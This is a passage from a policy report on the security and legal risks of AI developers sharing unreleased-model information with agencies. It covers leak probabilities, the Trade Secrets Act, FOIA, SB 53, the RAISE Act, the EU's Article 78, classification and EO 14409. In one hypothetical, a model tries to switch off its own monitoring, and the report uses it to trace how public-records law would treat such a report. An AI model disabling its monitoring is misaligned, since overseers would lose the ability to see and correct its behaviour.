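Supporters of disclosure can argue from this record that developers already leak, so telling an agency adds little risk. The argument is strongest for things a developer already shares widely. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and considered a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that each company had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one would do so is about 33%, and adding an agency with a 5% chance raises it only to about 36%.

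The argument is much weaker for a document that few people have seen. One custodian's carelessness doesn't justify giving a copy to another, because by the leak formula a second independent custodian adds some risk however leaky the first one is. Several of the industry's leaks happened after a developer trusted someone outside the company. A contractor's access and a breach at a supplier helped the Mythos users. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. Government staff have made similar mistakes, including one who accidentally exposed access to xAI's internal models in 2025.

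An agency's files may also be more useful to an attacker than ordinary company files. The developer has the same test results and security plans, but they are scattered among a huge number of other documents. Anyone searching Anthropic's 3,000 exposed files, for example, had to look past banners and logos. An agency's folder on a model would contain little of that material and would hold the documents that officials considered important, often with explanations for readers outside the company. Some might include the dangerous answers that a model gave in testing.

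A developer's poor record of keeping secrets weakens its case for withholding some kinds of information much more than others. A company that has accidentally published its own launch plans cannot plausibly claim that telling a regulator about the next launch creates a grave new danger. But that mistake does not make it safe to send the regulator a model's answers about biological weapons. For material that dangerous, whether the agency needs its own copy matters more than whether the agency is more careful than the company.

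### Security help from government

Contact with a government can also make a developer safer. If a company has a 10% chance of a leak each year and the agency it tells has a 5% chance, the government's help would have to cut the company's own risk to about 5.3% to keep the combined risk at 10%. For a company that starts at 40%, a cut to about 36.8% would be enough to keep the combined risk at 40%. The companies with the worst security therefore have the most to gain from such contact.

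Intelligence agencies can warn companies about foreign operations that the companies cannot detect themselves. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that the administration planned to tell AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate their defences, according to Security Management. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes classified threat briefings and government guidance on protecting unreleased models. It reports that some experts think commercial security products alone cannot currently protect any company's internet-connected systems against attack by a state.

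Outside testing could also help. AI Frontiers recommends exercises in which government specialists attack a developer as a hostile state would. The Commerce Department's inspector general found serious faults at BIS this way, and a similar exercise could reveal faults a developer has missed. The classifier tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute address a different problem, because classifiers prevent misuse of a model but do little to stop its theft.

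Commercial pressure alone may not produce enough security. AI Frontiers points out that strict measures such as isolated networks slow research, so a company that spends heavily on them may fall behind a careless rival. Companies also have an incentive to let others pay for security work that benefits the whole industry, such as fixing bugs in shared software.

Both articles say the government should learn more about unreleased models, even though theft is their main concern. *The Cipher Brief* warns that Chinese hackers could otherwise know more about the most advanced American models than American officials do.

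However, much of this help does not require developers to disclose anything about their models. The NSA does not need to read a company's test results to warn it that a foreign service is trying to recruit its engineers. Simulated attacks require more trust, since the testers need permission to break in and their report lists ways to do it. If an agency kept that report, the report would be among the most dangerous documents in its files.

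The quality of the help is also uncertain. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Trump administration has disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce Departments set up to fight such theft, IANS reports. If the reports about cryptography research are right, the agency offering protection may also pressure companies over what they study.

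### Thefts that nobody notices

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often thefts from AI developers go undetected, so developers cannot be reliably compared with agencies. The known cases are not encouraging. Anthropic learned of its exposed files from *Fortune*, and the OCC learned of its intruder from Microsoft.

Comparing known breaches probably makes developers look safer than they are, because they can keep more of their failures private. Inspectors general publish many of the federal agencies' failures, and agencies must tell Congress about major incidents. OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year, and the California and New York laws may not require developers to report even the theft of model weights.

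No leading American developer appears to have confirmed that anyone stole the weights of an unreleased model. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a foreign intelligence service that had copied the weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer could not see the service using them.

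## What stops officials from leaking or misusing what they see?

Agencies rely on their own rules and the threat of punishment to stop officials from leaking or misusing pre-release information, because encryption and intrusion alarms do little against a person who has permission to open the file. An official who reads the information can expose it by accident, take it to a new job, pass it to colleagues or trade on it.

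### An access key and two thumb drives

On 13 July 2025, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led until that May, posted a program on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The program contained an API key, a password that lets software send questions to a company's models. The key worked for at least 52 models from xAI, Musk's AI company, according to TechRadar's *DOGE employee leaks private xAI API key from sensitive database* (2025).

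A security firm that scans GitHub for exposed passwords noticed the key and emailed the employee, Marko Elez. The program soon disappeared from the site, but CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reports that the key still worked the next day. Only xAI could cancel it, so removing the program did not stop anyone who had already copied the key from using it.

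It is unclear how many of the 52 models were secret. AI Frontiers calls them all internal, but the name of the newest, grok-4-0709, includes the date xAI launched Grok 4 to the public.

It is also unclear how Elez got the key. Nothing suggests that xAI had given it to the government for testing, and Elez had long worked for Musk's companies. The case is therefore weak evidence that testing programmes leak, and better evidence that people carry passwords and bad habits between employers. Elez had already emailed unencrypted spreadsheets of personal information while examining the Treasury's payment system, according to CPO Magazine, and still had access to sensitive government databases.

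xAI was no more careful. That April, researchers found another key, to about 60 of its models, which had been online for about two months. Brian Krebs, the journalist who reported both leaks, attributed the earlier one to an xAI employee.

The bank-regulator employee whose thumb drives Giancarlo cited in 2016 copied the files deliberately. The employee took more than 10,000 records in November 2015, in the week before retiring (OCC 2016). The agency noticed the following September, and only because it had just forbidden staff to copy data onto removable drives without a supervisor's approval and was checking two years of past downloads. It never recovered the drives. The files were encrypted, which protects them from a stranger who finds the drives but may not protect them from the employee, who presumably knew the password. By October 2016 the agency had found no evidence that anyone had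 misused the files.

Linwei Ding also downloaded Google's files to his own computer shortly before he resigned, so an agency should look hardest for unusual copying when someone is about to leave. The new approval rule would make bulk copying difficult, but it would not stop anyone from photographing or remembering a six-page summary.

### Officials change jobs, and documents travel

Few people understand the most advanced models well enough to test them, and those who do often move between companies and government. Paul Christiano, who once ran a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute had agreements to test models from both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Christiano or Kelly misused a secret.

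Banning moves between government and AI companies would probably make the testing worse, because the agencies need the expertise. Federal ethics law limits how former officials may lobby the government for a new employer, but it does not generally stop them from joining a company they used to oversee. Banking has a stricter rule, which makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. There appears to be no equivalent for people who test AI models, although after a year most launch dates and test scores would be out of date.

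Documents can also reach new readers without anyone changing jobs. Giancarlo complained that nothing in the CFTC's proposal would stop its market oversight staff from passing source code to colleagues in the enforcement division. He added in a footnote that the oversight division had already disclosed confidential information by mistake while making special calls. Contractors are another group of readers, and both the OPM intruder and the unauthorised Mythos users got in through a contractor.

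### A tip worth trading on

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Officials could therefore profit from some of what they know about its models. News that Anthropic had delayed a release, or that a government test had found a serious flaw, could move its share price within minutes. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, but a single model matters less to them because they earn most of their revenue from advertising.

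The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that federal insider-trading law applies to executive-branch employees, who may not trade on important non-public information they learn at work. Criminal violations of securities law can carry up to 20 years in prison. The act was not written for state officials, but the general ban on trading on information in breach of a duty probably covers them.

The law is less certain when the secret is the government's own plan, such as a decision to publish a damaging test result. In one case, an employee of the agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, told a consultant about planned payment cuts, and the consultant told hedge-fund traders. A federal appeals court threw out most of the convictions in 2022, holding that the agency's plans were not property under the fraud laws that prosecutors had used. A developer's unpublished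 results are more likely to count as property, because they belong to a company that can sell or use them.

### The Trade Secrets Act

The *Trade Secrets Act* (18 U.S.C. § 1905) is the main federal law against officials who leak company secrets. It is a crime under the act for a federal officer or employee to disclose, without legal authority, information about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations that they learned through their work, including from reports the company filed with the agency. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their job.

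The section's wording leaves gaps that matter for AI. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee of the United States", which may not cover someone who has already left. Congress could have covered former staff explicitly, as it did by writing "is or was" for private-sector staff assigned to an agency under one exchange programme. Most contractors also seem to fall outside the section, because it covers anyone acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency but has no such phrase for other agencies. The section does not apply to state officials in California or New York.

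A CAISI employee who leaks a developer's training method faces up to one year in prison under the Trade Secrets Act. A neighbouring section sets a maximum of ten years for leaking market-moving crop information before its scheduled publication, or using it to speculate in that crop. That section covers anyone acting on the government's behalf, including contractors.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Theft of trade secrets, the crime for which a jury convicted Ding, carries up to ten years in prison and also applies to contractors and former officials. But prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner, so an official who exposed a key by accident would not be guilty. A company can also sue a person who stole its secret and any rival that knowingly uses it.

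The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the Trade Secrets Act does not let companies sue officials who break it. The Court did allow companies to challenge an agency's planned release before it happens, but this does not stop leaks, because the company gets no notice of them.

### Who can ask to see the information?

Officials may also disclose secrets lawfully in response to a public records request. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets a federal agency withhold trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that came from outside the government.

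For decades, courts generally treated information that companies were required to submit as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm.

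Congress had already added a separate harm test in 2016. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids the release. Judges have disagreed about what this test requires for company secrets, partly because the Trade Secrets Act may be a law that forbids their release.

A FOIA exemption lets an agency refuse a request but does not forbid it to disclose the information. The Trade Secrets Act does forbid disclosure of company secrets, and courts have read it to cover at least as much as Exemption 4.

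California, New York and the EU have written confidentiality rules into their AI laws. The state rules described below come from the statutory texts in AGORA and the New York State Senate bill, and the EU rules come mainly from *Article 78* of the EU AI Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect reports | "All necessary precautions" for internal-use reports | "All reasonable precautions" for internal-use reports | Respect confidentiality, with adequate and effective cybersecurity |
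| Who may read them | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff with authorisation | People involved in applying the act |
| Trade-secret risk when sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" it before passing on incident or whistleblower reports | Officials may consider it | The general duty of confidentiality applies |
| Public requests | Exempt | Exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies | The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless a stronger public interest favours release |
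| Deletion | No rule | No rule | Once the authority no longer needs the data |

California's need-to-know rule is stricter than New York's, because a manager in New York could authorise a whole office to see the information. New York's rule on sharing is also weaker, and that difference matters more, because only New York's law expressly lets officials pass on internal-use summaries.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers people whom the American laws miss. It binds the Commission, national authorities and any other person or organisation involved in applying the act, which would include contractors. A separate provision of the EU's treaties requires its officials to keep company secrets even after they leave. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data they strictly need. They must also delete the data, which addresses the mistake that made the OPM breach so large, although the article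 does not set a number of days.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) says that in the EU's wider design, "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality". Authorities get a model's technical documentation, while the public gets a summary of its training content.

### A journalist asks for a summary

Suppose a developer reports in an internal-use summary that an unreleased model tried to switch off its own monitoring during a research project. A journalist hears about it and asks California's Office of Emergency Services for the summary.

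The office normally has ten days to say whether it will release a record. It would almost certainly refuse, because SB 53 explicitly exempts internal-use reports. It would not have to show that the summary contained a trade secret or that its release would harm anyone. The journalist could sue, but a judge would have little to decide. From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual public report, but that report covers critical safety incidents in anonymised and aggregated form and does not have to mention internal-use summaries.

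In New York, the journalist would have a slightly better argument because of an apparent drafting error. The exemption in the New York State Senate text refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court might decide that legislators meant to exempt these reports anyway. Even if it didn't, the state's general records law would let the office withhold trade secrets and material that would substantially harm the company's competitive position if released. The journalist might then get the account of the model's behaviour without the technical details.

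SB 53 does not require the developer to send its summary to Washington. Suppose it gave CAISI a copy voluntarily, and CAISI promised to keep it confidential. A FOIA request would go roughly like this:

1. The agency finds the document. It normally has 20 working days to answer, though answers often take much longer.
2. If it might release any of the company's secrets, it notifies the developer, which can object.
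3. It decides whether each part is commercial. A product plan clearly is, but an account of a model disabling its monitor may not be. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences.
4. It asks whether the developer keeps the information private and whether the government promised to do so. Under *Argus Leader*, the promise makes withholding much easier.
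5. It considers whether release would cause foreseeable harm.
6. It releases whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

The journalist would probably receive a heavily redacted copy, or nothing. But the agency would have to justify what it withheld, and a judge could read the full document to check. If the agency decided to release too much, the developer could sue to stop it.

Exemption 4 protects only information that the agency obtained from outside the government, so it might not cover CAISI's own test results unless they revealed something the developer had supplied. CAISI might have to rely on another exemption to withhold them.

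### When must the government pay?

Legislators could make confidential reports public. Whether the government would then have to compensate the developers depends mainly on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides.

The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Disclosure could destroy that property, but it was a taking only if Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing marked data from those years would be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after the law changed in 1978 would not be a taking, because Monsanto knew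 the new terms. The Court would not block disclosure even of the 1972–1978 data, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

The same reasoning would apply to SB 53. If California decided in 2028 to publish every internal-use summary, developers could argue that the summaries they had already sent resembled the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978. They would have a much weaker case for summaries they sent after the change. A promise of confidentiality may therefore make it expensive for a state to publish reports it already holds, but it does not prevent the state from changing the rules for later ones.

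Some courts have found that companies could expect secrecy even when the government hadn't promised it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients, according to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025). The court relied on the long legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh worries that AI laws with unlimited trade-secret exemptions could create a similar tradition.

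xAI has already tried a takings argument against another California law, AB-2013, which makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data and has no exemption for trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, sets out its two claims. The first is that the state is simply appropriating its property, an argument that Hattingh believes nobody has ever won for trade secrets. The second asks the court to weigh xAI's economic loss, the public purpose of the law, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy.

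Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. A company can say that it filters its data without explaining how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. SB 53 and RAISE should be safer from such a challenge because they exempt trade secrets from publication and aim to prevent mass casualties. An internal-use summary is safer still because reporting a trade secret confidentially does not destroy it.

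A company usually can't claim compensation for a leak as a taking of its property, because a rogue official or a hacker has no authority to put that property to public use. The company may instead be able to sue the government for negligence or a similar wrong. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington let the drugmaker Jerome Stevens pursue such a claim after the Food and Drug Administration posted on its website what the company said were its manufacturing secrets. The government is generally immune when a claim concerns an official's policy judgment, but the court held that officials had no discretion to reveal trade secrets. A company would have a harder case if a hacker stole its secrets, because the government could argue that how much it spent on security was a policy judgment.

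### Safety information behind the exemption

Strong secrecy rules also create a danger, because they can hide information about a model's risks when that information is a trade secret. Hattingh gives the example of a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole test from its published safety framework, and outsiders could not then judge whether the test was any good.

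Companies can also label too much information as trade secrets. The definition of a trade secret is so broad that often only a lawsuit can settle whether a fact qualifies. Until then, a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing detail has a strong incentive to call it a trade secret.

Hattingh wrote about draft bills in September 2025, but the enacted laws have much the same weakness. SB 53 and RAISE let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction clauses do not give officials a procedure for checking these justifications. An earlier New York draft would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted framework, but the clause in the amended act does not.

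Hattingh proposes forbidding trade-secret redactions where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, while still allowing redactions for security. Hattingh would also let the attorney general see the redacted material and challenge the redactions, after hearing the company's objections. Officials would see a few more secrets, but the public would have a better reason to trust what the company published. New York's office may be able to make part of this change without new legislation, since its rulemaking powers could extend to further publication requirements, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

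Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar complaint about Europe. It argues that Article 78 holds regulators to an undefined standard of strict necessity, while companies can often block access merely by asserting confidentiality. This argument is more convincing for public access than for the AI Office's access, because Article 78 assumes that authorities will receive trade secrets and requires them to protect those secrets. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses a valid request for information about a general-purpose model.

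The public has the most difficulty with internal-use summaries, because if one were alarming and officials did nothing, people outside the company and the agency might never find out. A federal official who gave a company's secrets to a newspaper could be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act, and would probably lose the usual whistleblower protection, which does not cover public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits. The official could still go to an inspector general or, in many cases, to Congress. Agencies should make sure that staff who read the summaries know about these routes, which let them raise the alarm without publishing the secret.

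### What a court cannot undo

Laws against leaking work best on people with something to lose. A CAISI tester who sold a launch date would risk prison and losing their career, and the agency's records might show who had opened the file. The threat of punishment is much weaker if the agency keeps poor records, as the OCC's ten-month delay in noticing the thumb drives suggests.

The threat of prosecution barely affects a foreign intelligence service, whose officers can work from a country that will not extradite them. Even ordinary criminals can be hard to arrest. American authorities announced charges against Oleksandr Ieremenko over the theft of unpublished earnings from EDGAR. Eighteen months later, in July 2020, the State Department was offering up to $1 million for information leading to his arrest.

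Compensation also doesn't adequately make up for the loss of a secret. A court can order a rival that knowingly obtained a stolen training method to stop using it, and can make the thief pay damages. But the court has little power over a company in China, and if a newspaper publishes the method, competitors who had no part in the theft can generally use it.

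## Would classifying the information protect it?

Classification is meant to prevent disclosure, while laws against leaking mostly punish people afterward. The government classifies information when it formally judges that disclosure would harm national security. Only cleared people with a need to know may then read it, and only on approved computers and in approved buildings. A developer worried about the Commerce Department's email might well prefer an agency that keeps test results on a classified network.

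### How classification works

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the main rules for classification (Information Security Oversight Office, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). Only officials with specific authority may classify new information. The information must fall into a listed category, such as weapons, cryptology (making and breaking codes) or the weak points of systems that matter to national security, and the officials must be able to describe the damage its disclosure could cause. The damage they expect determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

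To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. About 4.2 million people were eligible for access in 2019, so requiring a clearance does little by itself to limit who can read the information, and protection depends mostly on the need-to-know rule.

The government keeps Secret and Top Secret files on separate networks that ordinary internet users cannot reach. Staff read the most sensitive files in guarded rooms and leave their phones outside. An official who leaks national defence secrets risks up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act, compared with one year for leaking a company's secrets under the Trade Secrets Act.

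These barriers would have stopped many of the intruders described earlier. The breaches at OPM, the Commerce Department and the OCC all involved unclassified systems. In November 2026 hackers got into another unclassified system, used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said the attack did not affect classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). This pattern is encouraging, but it probably makes classified networks look safer than they are, because the government has more reason and more power to keep a breach of one secret.

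Classification can also suit information that is sensitive only for a limited time. The official who classifies a document must set a date or event on which the secrecy ends. For a test score, that event could be the model's release. If the official cannot determine an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, by which time the score would no longer matter.

A developer might like the sharing rules less. Under the order, an agency that receives classified information may pass it to another agency without asking the originating agency, unless that agency has marked it as requiring permission. The developer is not an agency, so it would have to persuade officials to add that marking.

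### Can the government classify a company's secrets?

Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Control means the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information.

An NSA report on a model the agency tested clearly qualifies for classification, but a training method in a developer's own files does not, however dangerous it might be. A summary that a developer writes for a federal agency is a less clear case. Officials could argue that the company produced it for the government, and the company could reply that it had only described facts that belong to it.

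Even if the agency classified its copy, the same facts would normally remain unclassified at the company, where employees could keep discussing them in an ordinary chat program. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the company has a 10% chance of a leak each year and the agency 5%. If classification cut the agency's risk to 1% but left the company's unchanged, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 14.5% to 10.9%.

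States cannot use the classification system, because only federal officials can classify information. The internal-use summaries that developers send to California, and will soon send to New York, therefore depend on those states' own confidentiality rules for protection.

Two federal laws do impose secrecy on private work. The more drastic is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this "born secret" rule applies even to a student who works out a bomb design from public sources. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, did roughly that in 1976, and the government classified the result.

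In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public material. A judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates freedom of the press.

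Zhang and Henderson think a model that gave bomb-making instructions could well be communicating restricted data, the act's term for these secrets. They also suggest that the weights might be born secret if the developer released them publicly and people could extract the nuclear information. If the developer kept the weights private and could filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret.

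The government seems to have used this power over private work very rarely. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, once reported only one known case. It issued a correction after one current and one former Energy Department official each recalled another case, involving laser technologies for separating isotopes and for nuclear fusion.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and argues that the authority would have to come from Congress. But the precedent is awkward, because the people and papers in nuclear research were already inside a secret government project. *Security Classification of Information* describes how the original act of 1946 continued the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Advanced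 AI developed in private companies that employ many foreigners, and researchers have published much of the science. A born-secret rule for training methods would immediately make thousands of engineers responsible for handling classified information.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower because it covers only inventions that someone tries to patent. It requires the government to impose secrecy orders on some patent applications, even for wholly private inventions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the orders range from a simple export ban to full classification, and 6,471 were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Patents are public, so a developer that wants to keep a training method as a trade secret will not apply for one, and the act therefore does not cover the methods that companies guard most closely.

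| | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | National security information in listed categories | Certain nuclear information | Inventions in patent applications |
| Does it reach purely private work? | No | Yes | Yes, once someone applies for a patent |
| When secrecy begins | When an authorised official classifies the information | At creation | When the government issues an order |
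| Likeliest use for AI | An agency's own test results | A model's answers about bomb design, and possibly some weights | A training method that a developer tries to patent |

The government can restrict a private model without classifying anything. On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security used its export control authority to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that nobody had ever used that authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Export controls can limit who receives a technology, but they do not provide the networks and guarded rooms that protect classified information.

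Much still depends on the companies' cooperation, as the history of cryptography shows. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a university professor, but withdrew the order within months, after protests. The House Committee on Government Operations then studied invention secrecy, public cryptography and restricted nuclear data in one report.

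*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, which helps to explain the reported request to pause it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. The secrets belonged to the companies, and Executive Order 13526 doesn't cover mathematics that a company works out for itself, so a request may have been the simplest tool available. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

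### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Classified testing of AI predates the current arrangement. In October 2024 President Joe Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, and the government was already testing whether Anthropic's AI would reveal sensitive nuclear information (Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024)). Classified settings are useful for this because an examiner has to know a secret to recognise it in a model's answer, and outside testers do not know it.

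President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, concerns cyberattacks. Only the first of its two main parts is expressly secret.

The first is a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The process also sets the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

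The second part is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would be covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can fix their own security before attackers have it. The White House order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It also rules out reading this section of the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

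That list of subjects covers most of the dangers developers complain about, but the order does not specify how many officials may use a model, whether the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, or when the government must delete its records. If such rules exist, they are in the framework.

In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part in the current arrangement (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If the NSA saw every model, the danger of pooling many companies' secrets would be greatest there, although its networks may be the government's best.

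### The framework that nobody outside has read

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that its AI framework was complete but would not describe it. The official implied that the framework was unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies. The AI Now Institute lists those three, along with Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, among the companies that would see the details.

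Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the programme. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. It sued on 1 September.

The government handed over 132 pages in September, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of what it was withholding:

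- The framework itself runs to seven pages and carries the date 31 July. The government cited three exemptions, including the one for classified information.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, is the only record that the government identified as covering the programme's legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government argued that the names came from confidential customer lists.

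The letter said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Part of the framework may have been classified from the start, or officials may have classified it after Protect Democracy requested it. Executive Order 13526 allows classification after a request, but only one document at a time and with a senior official personally involved. It also forbids classification to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The classification level is unclear from the letter, because "grave damage" falls between the definitions of Secret and Top Secret.

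Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

### Leaks by people with clearances

Secret networks keep most outsiders away. Three famous losses show what can happen anyway.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied classified documents and gave many of them to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee later put the total he took at 1.5 million. Snowden had a clearance, and his work as a systems administrator had given him unusually wide access. Administrators are a weak point in any need-to-know system, because they may be able to open files they have no reason to read.

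Jack Teixeira had a similar job in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintaining computer systems for an intelligence unit. For more than a year, he posted secrets to a chat group on Discord, a platform popular with gamers. The FBI arrested the 21-year-old airman in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Air Force investigators found that colleagues had noticed Teixeira breaking the rule against looking at intelligence without a need to know, but some supervisors failed to report it properly, and he kept his access.

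The third loss is the most relevant to AI, because the thieves took working tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. When the group released it in April 2017, many computers still lacked the fix that Microsoft had issued a month earlier. In May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. In June it helped to spread NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage worldwide by the White House's estimate.

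An unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws might cause similar damage if it leaked, especially in a version with reduced safeguards. So might a list of unfixed flaws that such a model had found during government tests, though a leaked test score would not. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it attacks foreign computers as well as defending American ones. It may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret for its own use, which would leave everyone with the same software exposed if the secret got out.

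Three cases among millions of people with clearances don't establish a leak rate, and neither do the four regulators' breaches. A testing programme could also avoid some of the conditions that helped Snowden and Teixeira. With a few dozen files and a short list of readers, an agency could log every time someone opened a document and check the logs weekly.

### Did an AI model break into classified systems?

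AI may also be making classified networks easier to attack. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reports that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together. The official said that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

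Finding a vulnerability is very different from exploiting it. The public accounts also leave out where the model started. The agencies had invited the search, whereas a foreign attacker would first have to get onto a network with no ordinary route from the internet. That is difficult but possible. In 2008, an infected flash drive carried malicious software into the US military's classified networks.

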